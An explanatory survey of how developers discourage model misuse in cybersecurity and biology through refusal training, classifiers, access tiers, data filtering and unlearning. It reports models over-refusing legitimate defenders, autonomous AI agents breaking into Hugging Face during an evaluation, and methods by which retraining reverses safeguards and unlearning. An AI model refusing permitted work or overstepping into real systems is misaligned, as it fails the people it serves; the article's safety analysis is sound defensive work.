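# Training language models to discourage specific kinds of misuse while keeping legitimate use

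## What it means to discourage one kind of misuse

A large language model is an AI system that writes text and computer code, and increasingly operates software, in response to a user's instructions. The leading models do skilled work in fields such as computer security and biology, and some of their users want to cause harm. Discouraging one kind of misuse means making the model less useful for a particular harmful purpose, such as writing code that breaks into other people's computers or planning a biological weapon, while students, doctors and security staff can still get help with related work. This is narrower than withholding the model or trying to prevent it from learning anything about the field.

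### Misuse patterns and dual-use requests

The developer first has to define the misuse pattern it wants to discourage. A misuse pattern is a kind of harmful use, described precisely enough that two reviewers would usually label the same request the same way. "Hacking" is too broad to qualify, because it covers both breaking into computer systems illegally and testing their security with permission.

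In computer security, a harmless request can differ only a little from a harmful one. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of one request, each adding a little to the one before. In the first, the user asks a model to scan a private codebase for syntax errors, which would not help an attacker. Scanning the same code for common security vulnerabilities would help slightly, since an attacker must find a flaw before exploiting it. If the user also asks for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, the model does the main technical work of an attack. In the last version, the model also looks for targets on the internet and runs the exploit against them, which leaves the user with almost nothing to do.

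A proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real, is often a middle step between finding the flaw and exploiting it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks built on existing vulnerabilities, illustrates the steps with an old bug in PHP, a programming language used for websites. An analysis of the bug explains that poor error handling in one function could make the program write outside its allotted memory. A proof of concept makes PHP crash, which confirms the bug but gives an attacker little beyond the crash. A public exploit for the same bug opens a remote command line on the server. Other proofs of concept can be more dangerous than this one, and some are close to working exploits.

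A dual-use request can serve either legitimate or harmful ends, and its text alone does not show which the user intends. The vulnerability scan is a standard example. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wants defenders to use them for such scans, but notes that attackers could run the same scan before an attack. Biology has many such cases too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they hope to protect people from, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom.

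Users' stated purposes are unreliable evidence of misuse because anyone can make one up, yet models respond to them. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions, with different preambles, and all three refused one and complied with the other. Whether a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and why, and the text mostly can't establish either. Wybitul (2025) concludes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a system that judges requests by content alone will turn away some legitimate users and let some harmful requests pass, wherever it draws the line.

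### How a model is made, and where a measure can act

A language model is a large network of simple calculations, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights through training, not by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training in some detail.

Pretraining comes first and uses the most computing power. The developer collects a large body of text, much of it from the internet, and trains the network to predict how each passage continues, adjusting its weights after each error. Over weeks or months, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of science. Most of the finished model's knowledge, including of viruses and memory bugs, comes from this stage. The result, called a base model, can continue a text but doesn't consistently answer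 questions or decline to answer them.

In fine-tuning on examples, the developer shows the model requests paired with good answers and adjusts the weights so that its own answers come to resemble them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or an automatic grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use both steps to improve safety and skill. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes using example answers to teach the model how to respond to risky requests, then a reward to refine that behaviour. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model, with a chat window, user accounts, filters and tools.

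A developer can act against misuse at any of these points. It can leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data (data filtering). It can change the weights afterwards to suppress knowledge (unlearning), or confine one capability to a separate part of the weights from the start. It can train how the model responds to requests. It can train a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels requests or outputs as within or outside a misuse pattern. It can also set different terms of access for different users. Anthropic, for example, runs a verification programme with one tier for defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis, another for authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and a third for the most sensitive targets and techniques.

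Three methods leave the capability in place and try to control how it is used. Refusal-style discouragement trains the model to decline a harmful request, or to help only as far as is safe. Detection puts a classifier beside the model, and the developer decides whether a flag leads to a block, a warning, a human review or a switch to a weaker model. Structural prevention builds the model so that an operator can turn a capability off. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) do this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by steering most of what the network learns from, say, virology papers into a small added module, which the operator can then disable for some users and leave running for others.

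The alternative is to remove the capability for everyone, by filtering the training data or by unlearning. Roland and colleagues argue for removal because refusal training and classifiers restrict a model's outputs but "leave the underlying capability intact", so anyone who gets past them can still use it. But removal also takes the capability away from legitimate users. That loss is greater when the harmful skill is hard to separate from the useful one, as exploiting flaws is from finding them.

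### Two kinds of error

Any measure that sorts requests will sometimes let a harmful one through (missed misuse, or a false negative) and sometimes decline or block a legitimate one (over-refusal, or a false positive).

An invented example shows how the two errors are linked. Suppose 1,000 requests about software flaws arrive, 50 of them misuse, and a classifier scores each from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to exploit-writing. If the developer blocks everything above 80, the classifier stops 30 of the 50 harmful requests and 20 legitimate ones. The developer decides that 20 misses are too many and lowers the threshold to 50. Now only 5 harmful requests get through, but the classifier blocks 190 legitimate ones, a fifth of all legitimate requests. Because the scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap, moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both at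 once, the developer needs scores that overlap less. *Navigating Dual-Use*, from the security company Irregular, where several of Linder's co-authors work, similarly concludes that every refusal policy will produce both errors and that a more accurate one can reduce both.

Current models mostly fail to refuse risky requests without also refusing legitimate ones. Saebo and colleagues tested ten models and found none that was both helpful and careful. They counted flaw analysis and the less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, and the rest as risky. Of the seven models whose weights are private, five refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three models with public weights rarely refused anything, and they carried out between 59% and 64% of the risky tasks on which the researchers could check success. All the tasks in the test involve real or realistic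 vulnerabilities, so many are close to the line between safe and risky, and refusal rates in everyday use should be much lower.

Models also over-refuse people whose purpose is clearly legitimate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations, all from a sanctioned competition in defending computer systems, and models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. These words are a poor indicator of misuse because defenders need the same vocabulary as attackers.

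Sometimes a model refuses a legitimate request when the user most needs help. In July 2026 autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Saebo and colleagues identify them as OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face added that it did not regard this as an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

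The two errors rarely do equal harm. Linder and colleagues observe that the benefits of defensive help add up across a wide population, while a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. Where a single miss could be catastrophic, as with a biological weapon, a developer may reasonably accept many over-refusals. Anthropic does so deliberately with what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block so that they miss fewer harmful ones. It released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and some weeks later a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. This is encouraging evidence, though not proof, that better detection eases the trade-off. Anthropic's own diagram shows the boundary moving as well as the classifier becoming more discerning. In its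 announcement, Anthropic gives no matching figure for missed misuse and says only that the new version is still generally triggered by harmful and dual-use research.

A developer can also ease the trade-off by using information from outside the request. If it has checked that a user works for a hospital or a security firm, it can distinguish that user's request from an identical one sent by someone else. Wybitul's proposal relies on this, as does Irregular's advice to consider responses between "allow" and "refuse", such as allowing a request but monitoring the account, or allowing it after an identity check.

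### Hosted models and downloadable ones

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer keeps control of the model after release. This is true of a hosted model, which runs on servers the company controls. The company can put a classifier between users and the model, check accounts, watch for abuse and ban people. It can also restore an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did when outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

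An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how releasing the weights limits a developer's control. The developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it out. The developer also cannot see who is using the model or for what, and cannot recall or change copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, for example, has had more than three million downloads a month.

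People who download a model can also retrain it, which can remove even safeguards built into the weights. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this sufficiently difficult. Retraining the very largest models may already be difficult. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

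None of this makes publishing weights a mistake. Tse and colleagues list benefits including independent scrutiny, research that needs access to a model's internals, and defence on one's own premises, which is what Hugging Face needed in July. But published weights also limit what safeguards on any hosted model can achieve. Open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A company that stops its own model from writing a certain class of exploit may therefore delay attacks rather than prevent them. That can still be well worth doing, because it gives defenders some months to patch before a determined attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

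### What counts as success

A measure works if it leads to less actual misuse, at a tolerable cost to legitimate users, and goes on doing so under pressure.

A model can refuse a thousand harmful test questions without preventing any actual misuse, since the people who ask such questions may rephrase them, use another model or look the answer up. What matters is uplift, meaning how much further the model takes someone towards a harmful goal than the tools they already had. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw just before then would have given an attacker an extraordinary advantage, but finding it today provides no uplift because every scanner detects it, so blocking that request protects nobody.

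How much harm to legitimate users is acceptable is a judgement that measurement can inform but not settle. That harm includes the refusals measured above and whatever the refused people then fail to do, such as patching a security flaw. Saebo and colleagues report results at several refusal thresholds rather than naming one as correct, and leave the choice to whoever bears the risk. A threshold that suits questions about biological weapons would be far too strict for questions about network scanning.

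Pressure comes from people who want the blocked help and keep trying. Bengio and colleagues describe a public effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of leading models, and report that attack success rates have been falling but remain relatively high. When a model's weights are public, people trying to get around the safeguards can also retrain it. A measure can be useful without being unbreakable, but its value depends on how much skill, time and money it takes to break. Testing the model only with plainly worded requests cannot show this.

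## Defining the misuse pattern

Before a developer can train a model against one kind of misuse, someone has to define that misuse in writing. Linder and colleagues describe the usual process, in which a company drafts a detailed policy, people and other models produce examples from it, and the developer trains on those examples. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI has a written specification for each category of risky request. In fine-tuning, a model reads the specification before drafting example answers, and a second model, given the same specification, discards the unsafe ones. In reinforcement learning, the safety score measures how closely an answer follows the specification. Developers also use their policies for testing. Anthropic had a language model apply the company's policy to real traffic to identify purely defensive sessions, then counted how many its classifiers would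 block.

A mistake in the definition spreads to the training data, the reward, the classifier's labels and often the test. If a policy wrongly counts incident response as hacking, the model will learn to refuse to help people responding to incidents, and a test graded under the same policy will score those refusals as correct.

### Intent or content

A definition of misuse can depend on what the user intends or on what the request would accomplish. Intent matters because a penetration tester and a criminal may run the same commands. But the model usually has only the user's own statements as evidence of intent, and current models handle that evidence badly.

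Linder and colleagues compared how models responded to the same request under two preambles. The request was to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to hold passwords, copy them elsewhere and delete the access logs. Models refused or complied depending on the preamble. Security experts who ignored the preamble judged that the request would carry out core steps of a theft and had limited defensive value. By that standard, models were wrong when they complied. The same paper reports that three leading models refused to help collect posts from websites that try to block automated tools, a task arguably less harmful than stealing passwords.

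OpenAI's o3 model made a similar mistake. Yuan and colleagues asked it twice for the same electrical specifications for remotely igniting a firework material. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. The user didn't mention a purpose in either case.

Linder and colleagues conclude that a policy should judge the technical content of a request and disregard its stated purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* recommends nearly the opposite, that systems should reason about intent and authorisation instead of reacting to words that also appear in attacks. In its sample, models refused defenders more often when the defenders explicitly said they were authorised to do the task, possibly because the models treated the justification as a sign of manipulation.

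The two papers agree that the problem is models reacting to wording, but they propose different remedies, and each has a drawback. A policy based only on content has to give a defender and an attacker the same answer if they send the same request. A policy based on intent can treat them differently, but only if it has evidence of intent that an attacker can't simply type. Checking who the user is provides some of that evidence. OpenAI took this approach in August 2026 with GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, the company trained that model to refuse fewer "higher-risk dual-use" requests and offered it only to vetted users.

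Anyone can claim a good purpose, but an attacker has no reason to announce a bad one, so a stated harmful aim is still fairly strong evidence of misuse, except in fiction and jokes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level of access, including the one for teams that test power grids. A sensible default is to judge requests by their content, with looser limits for users whose role the developer has checked and stricter ones for anyone who states a harmful aim.

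### Five properties of a request

Reviewers can judge content consistently only if they know what to look for. Linder and colleagues propose five properties and rate each on a scale of four or five levels.

Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack that the model would carry out if it did everything the user asked. It has four levels, and each of the codebase requests described earlier is an example of one. The syntax check makes no contribution or almost none, the vulnerability scan makes a minimal one, the exploit makes a meaningful one, and the request to find and attack targets as well is full or near-full automation. Reviewers weigh how much work remains rather than how many steps remain. If the same action could serve several attacks, they rate it by the one it would advance most.

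Offensive risk is the harm to expect if the user is an attacker. Reviewers consider how far the damage could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and how soon defenders would notice. Tightening the permissions in a company's access policy carries negligible risk. Altering a hospital's backup power system so that emergency power may come on late carries the highest risk, because people could die.

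Technical complexity is the level of expertise a correct answer would show, from none to that of someone with ten or more years in security. Higher complexity can increase both the harm and the benefit of answering. An attacker gains little from an answer that any novice could find with a web search, but a good deal from one that would otherwise take an expert. A small organisation without an expert also gains from the expert-level answer.

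Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve someone's security. The benefit of searching a traffic log for signs of intrusion is rated as significant because it helps against many kinds of attack. Even a simulated attack can have some benefit, since organisations attack their own systems to test them.

Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often honest users would make such a request. Antivirus scans are routine, but almost no defender asks for a script that encrypts a computer's system files. The rating mainly shows how many people a refusal would inconvenience. Linder and colleagues also treat rarity as a weak sign of malice, so intent plays a small part in a framework designed to exclude it. They caution that much legitimate maintenance is also rare.

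The properties combine into two estimates. The first is how much a single answer would help an attacker, which depends on the harm of the attack and how much more likely the answer makes it to succeed. The second is how much answering such requests would help defenders overall, which depends on the requests' benefit and frequency. Linder and colleagues sketch three policies rather than prescribing a formula or threshold. The strictest allows only low-risk requests with at least moderate defensive benefit. Under this policy, a model would refuse to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest stronger ones because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though the task contributes almost nothing to an attack. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy would block many useful requests. The other two policies use all five properties and allow the review.

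Existing catalogues of attack techniques are a poor substitute for these ratings. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for help making a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue, puts both under the same technique. The experts rated the Windows request as more common among legitimate users, less risky and less demanding, so a developer could reasonably allow the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

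Linder and colleagues call the framework a "structured synthesis of expert judgment" rather than an objective measurement. Their experts disagreed little about contribution, but their ratings of frequency were highly subjective because they depended on where each expert had worked. The researchers would prefer to estimate frequency from usage data.

Some of the published ratings are open to question. Two of the example requests would each stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about one range of internet addresses. The experts rated the first as contributing almost nothing to an attack, with low risk, and the second as making a minimal contribution, with medium risk. The requests do differ, since the first also sets up a new intrusion detection system. But the second mentions transferring data outside business hours without triggering alerts, and that wording may have influenced experts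 who were trying to ignore intent. The framework also rates each request separately, so it can miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces.

### Four categories of cybersecurity use

A company that has to label thousands of requests may prefer a list of activities to five ratings. In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories it trains Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish.

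| Category | Examples | Intended treatment for general users |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data off its owner's devices | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
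| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response, education | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

The list reflects much the same trade-off as the five properties. Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders, but acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection. This test is broader than the one on a help page for its Opus and Sonnet models, which describes prohibited uses as "almost always used maliciously". In the high-risk category, whether work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation, so verified users can get access. Anthropic's approach to biology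 is simpler, with a single band of dual-use content, all of which it blocks.

A list is quicker to apply, but the five ratings help more with requests that nobody anticipated. A developer could use both, rating each activity to decide where it belongs and then giving labellers the finished list. The list should also state what it excludes. Anthropic puts scams, cheating in games and web scraping outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, because other classifiers cover some of these and the company doesn't consider the rest harmful. Without such exclusions, labellers may apply "cyber misuse" to anything that seems suspicious and involves a computer.

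The written definition also has to stay separate from what the classifier blocks. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* tells users that a block doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules. In July the company listed reverse-engineering malware as benign, yet in October its *Cyber Verification Program* gave malware analysis as an example of work that its classifiers might interrupt for unverified users. If a developer trains the next classifier on what the last one blocked, the old classifier's safety margin becomes part of the definition, and any new margin is added to it. Labels should come from the written definition, and the developer can decide afterwards how cautious to be.

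Finding vulnerabilities is the hardest activity to classify, because defenders need to do it constantly and attackers must do it before they can exploit a flaw. Under the July rule, Anthropic aimed to block it only where other widely available models could not find the same flaw. Otherwise, blocking it would deprive defenders of help without hindering attackers much. The rule came soon after a dispute over this point. In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several flaws, and the US government responded by placing export controls on the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

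The rule follows uplift closely, but the boundary moves whenever rival models improve. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of memory bug, a request to look for it is high-risk dual use. Once a rival releases a model that can find the same bug, the request becomes low-risk, although neither its wording nor its sender has changed. Earlier labels are now wrong, and a reviewer can't discover this by reading the request, so someone has to keep testing the rival models. Another problem is that if every developer adopted the rule, the most capable model that anyone offers without restrictions would set the limit for all of them.

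Within weeks Anthropic had adopted a simpler rule. With Claude Opus 5, also released in July, it allowed every user to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocked searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. In September Anthropic extended the change to Fable 5.1, reasoning that people who search binaries are more often attackers without access to the source code. A labeller can usually tell source code from a binary at a glance, without knowing what other models can do. But the rule is cruder, because some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries, as Anthropic accepts, and attackers can read open-source code as easily as anyone else.

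Irregular suggests a time limit for the related decision of whether a model should write exploits for publicly known flaws. A developer might have the model refuse when a flaw has just been published and allow the same request later, when most systems should have the patch. This boundary also moves, but labellers can apply it by looking up when the flaw was published.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

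Both schemes so far sort requests, but OpenAI changed its policy on illicit wrongdoing to apply to the model's answer. Under the old policy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the model refused if a request sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new threshold is "meaningful facilitation", a response that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Giving step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosing sensitive data and supplying ideas can all do this. More actionable or targeted help is more likely to cross the threshold.

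Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks which strategies car thieves find most effective. Under the old policy, the model could refuse because the question is so close to a request for criminal advice. The new policy allows a broad overview of commonly known methods, but not the detail that would help someone steal a car.

Linder and colleagues rate contribution on the assumption that the model does everything the user asks, and the rating then informs a decision to allow or refuse. OpenAI instead judges the answer the model actually gives, so the same request can have both a permitted and a forbidden answer. This allows safe completion, where training can reward the model for being as helpful as the policy allows. The approach suits biology particularly well because, as Yuan and colleagues note, most high-risk biology questions are dual-use, and the danger depends on how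 detailed and actionable the answer is. A reviewer may struggle to tell whether a student or a would-be attacker asked about a virus, but has a better chance of telling whether an answer contains a usable laboratory procedure.

"Materially" is still a matter of judgement, though OpenAI's list of kinds of help narrows the question. An overview that would be useless to a professional could help a beginner, so reviewers will disagree unless the policy specifies whose barrier to misuse counts and what else that person could easily find.

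The policy makes one exception, for users who openly state a harmful intent. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline courteously, even when the information they ask for is general enough to be allowed. The exception won't stop a careful attacker, who can simply leave the statement out, but it hardly affects legitimate users, provided that reviewers apply it only to what people say. Inferring intent from a request's tone is much less reliable. Yuan and colleagues call intent labels relatively subjective, give "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example, and report that their intent classifier marked some arguably dual-use requests as malicious.

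### Testing the definition on people

A definition is ready for training when people who had no part in writing it can apply it and mostly agree. Other developers can adapt the method Linder and colleagues used to develop their properties. Experts wrote requests they expected to be benign, dual-use or malicious, and rated them. They then searched for pairs with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might still treat differently. Each such pair meant the framework was missing something, so the experts added or redefined properties until they could find no obvious counterexamples.

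For exploit-writing, a developer could begin with pairs of similar requests that deserve different treatment. One pair might be a request to find a flaw in some source code and suggest a fix, and a request to find the same flaw and write a working exploit. Another could be requests for the same analysis of source code and of a compiled binary. In biology, a developer could pair a request for a general explanation of why vaccine makers grow a pathogen with a request for a detailed protocol for growing it. The set also needs pairs that deserve the same treatment, such as one request with two different innocent-sounding preambles. If reviewers label those differently, they are judging the preamble instead of the requested content.

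At least two reviewers should then label every request using only the written definition. They should not see each other's labels, know which requests form a pair, or know what answer the author expected. Shuffling the requests helps, because reviewers who see two versions side by side will probably infer that the difference between them matters.

A high rate of agreement between reviewers can make a definition look better than it is. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers label the same 200 requests. Each marks 40 as within the misuse pattern and the other 160 as outside it, and they agree on 170, or 85%. But two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, where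 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 55 requests that at least one reviewer marked as within the pattern, both marked only 25. Two classifiers, each trained on one reviewer's labels, would learn noticeably different boundaries.

The reviewers' disagreements show what to revise. Sometimes the wording is vague, as when a policy bans "exploits" without specifying whether a proof of concept that only crashes a program counts. Sometimes the reviewers need a fact that the request doesn't contain, such as whether the user has permission, and the policy must then specify what to assume without it. Sometimes they understand the rule but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and whoever is responsible for the policy has to decide. Linder and colleagues recommend combining labels from several people, since even experienced professionals differ. This reduces the effect of one person's quirks, but if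 the rule is vague, taking the majority label hides the problem without fixing it.

After each revision, reviewers should label new requests, because they may remember the answers to the old ones. The developer should also date the definition and record any outside facts it relies on, such as what rival models can do, to know which labels to check when those facts change.

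## Whether to remove the capability or discourage its misuse

After defining the misuse pattern, the developer has to decide whether the model should have the capability at all. Removal suits knowledge that is dangerous, narrow and of little use to honest people. Some virology fits that description, but very little software security does.

Besides data filtering and unlearning, a developer can withhold the specialised practice that turns general skill into a dangerous one.

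### Filtering the training data

A model learns much of its specialist knowledge from a small share of its training text. Data filtering removes this share before training, but that text is hard to find among hundreds of millions of documents at a reasonable cost.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology that could contribute to a weapon out of the pretraining data. They had a language model list telltale terms, such as "pathogen", from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. A text search passed the documents that contained fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. A small classifier then read the rest and rejected those that looked dangerous. Because it had so little to read, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

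The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on unfiltered data. For a second, they dropped every document that the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining set. For a third, they used the classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep in the last stage of training, which used higher-quality text, and it kept almost half of them. A word list alone therefore discards a lot of text that a closer reading would keep.

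O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need but leave out the most sensitive material. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

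The main argument for filtering, though, is that it makes the capability harder to restore by retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, discusses evidence that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain intact. That helps explain why a little retraining can undo the fine-tuning. An attacker who retrains a filtered model has to teach it the subject rather than uncover knowledge it already has.

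O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to exclude, and the models still showed substantial resistance. The best safeguards the researchers added after training withstood less than a tenth as much retraining. One was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. Retraining the filtered models on such articles had no effect on what they knew about biological threats.

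This is a lot of resistance by the field's standards, but not in absolute terms. The retraining used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be collecting suitable text, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make and dangerous material would be harder to collect. That obstacle is weaker in computer security than in biology, because anyone can download working exploits for old flaws.

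Filtering whole documents can also miss dangerous fragments in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some French from phrases in those documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. If an article on hydroponic farming mentions salmonella in passing, the filter can remove those words and leave the rest.

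Their models were too small to show dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. A classifier judged each token in context, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. In one version, medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model did not learn to predict them. In the other, which they call removal, a blank marker replaced each medical token.

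Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, a model trained on data with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a 30th of the computing power. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but had no measurable effect on their knowledge of subjects further from medicine.

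The figure of 7,000 does not mean the filter is 7,000 times harder to undo. Rathi and Radford retrained the largest models until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one. Undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, a leading unlearning method. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a much weaker result for that method than O'Brien and colleagues obtained. The two studies differ in subject, model size, comparison safeguards and definition of recovery, so neither shows how much protection a new filter would give.

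Developers may be able to do better than filtering alone. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with one billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

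Some developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

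It is harder to tell what developers of general language models do. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific about one language model, whose developer filtered out not-safe-for-work content and sensitive personal data and plans to add filters for individual harms.

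### Unlearning and its reversal

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining. Li and colleagues developed one of the most widely used methods, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), alongside WMDP. RMU acts on the model's representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer.

The developer collects a forget set, such as papers on dangerous virology, and a retain set of ordinary text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. It then picks a layer, draws a random direction *u*, and multiplies it by a number *c* to get a fixed target. Finally, it adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

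‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + β · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here *h* is the representation in the model under training and *h₀* is the one in the frozen copy. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains, the first term pulls the representations of dangerous text towards the random target. The second term penalises any change in the representations of ordinary text, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

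Suppose, to simplify, that a representation consisted of only two numbers. A sentence about growing a virus starts at (3, 1) and its target is (6, 8), so the first term is 3² + 7² = 58, and training reduces this term towards zero. A sentence about baking starts at (2, 5), and the second term grows if its representation moves away from that point in any direction.

The later layers compute the answer from these representations. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives the example of a model that should forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If RMU moves the representations of both facts to the same point, the later layers receive the same input for both parents and must give the same answer.

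RMU does well on the usual tests. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that RMU cut one model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64% to 30%, while its general knowledge score fell by one percentage point. But briefly retraining the model on unrelated material restored the biology score to about 62%.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had been made to unlearn, then tested them on other unlearned facts that could not be inferred from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Since the retraining could not have taught them these answers, most of the information must still have been in the weights.

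Researchers are trying to make unlearning last longer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes RMU's weakness to changing representations largely along the main directions in which they vary, where changes are easy to reverse. The paper proposes a version that works along minor directions instead. Shkabrii and colleagues train the representations to reveal as little as possible about the next word, rather than collapsing them all to one point. Their method had the best average balance between forgetting and usefulness across eight tests, though they acknowledge that formal guarantees of forgetting are still lacking. Before relying on either method in a downloadable model, a developer should test it against at least as much retraining as O'Brien and colleagues used.

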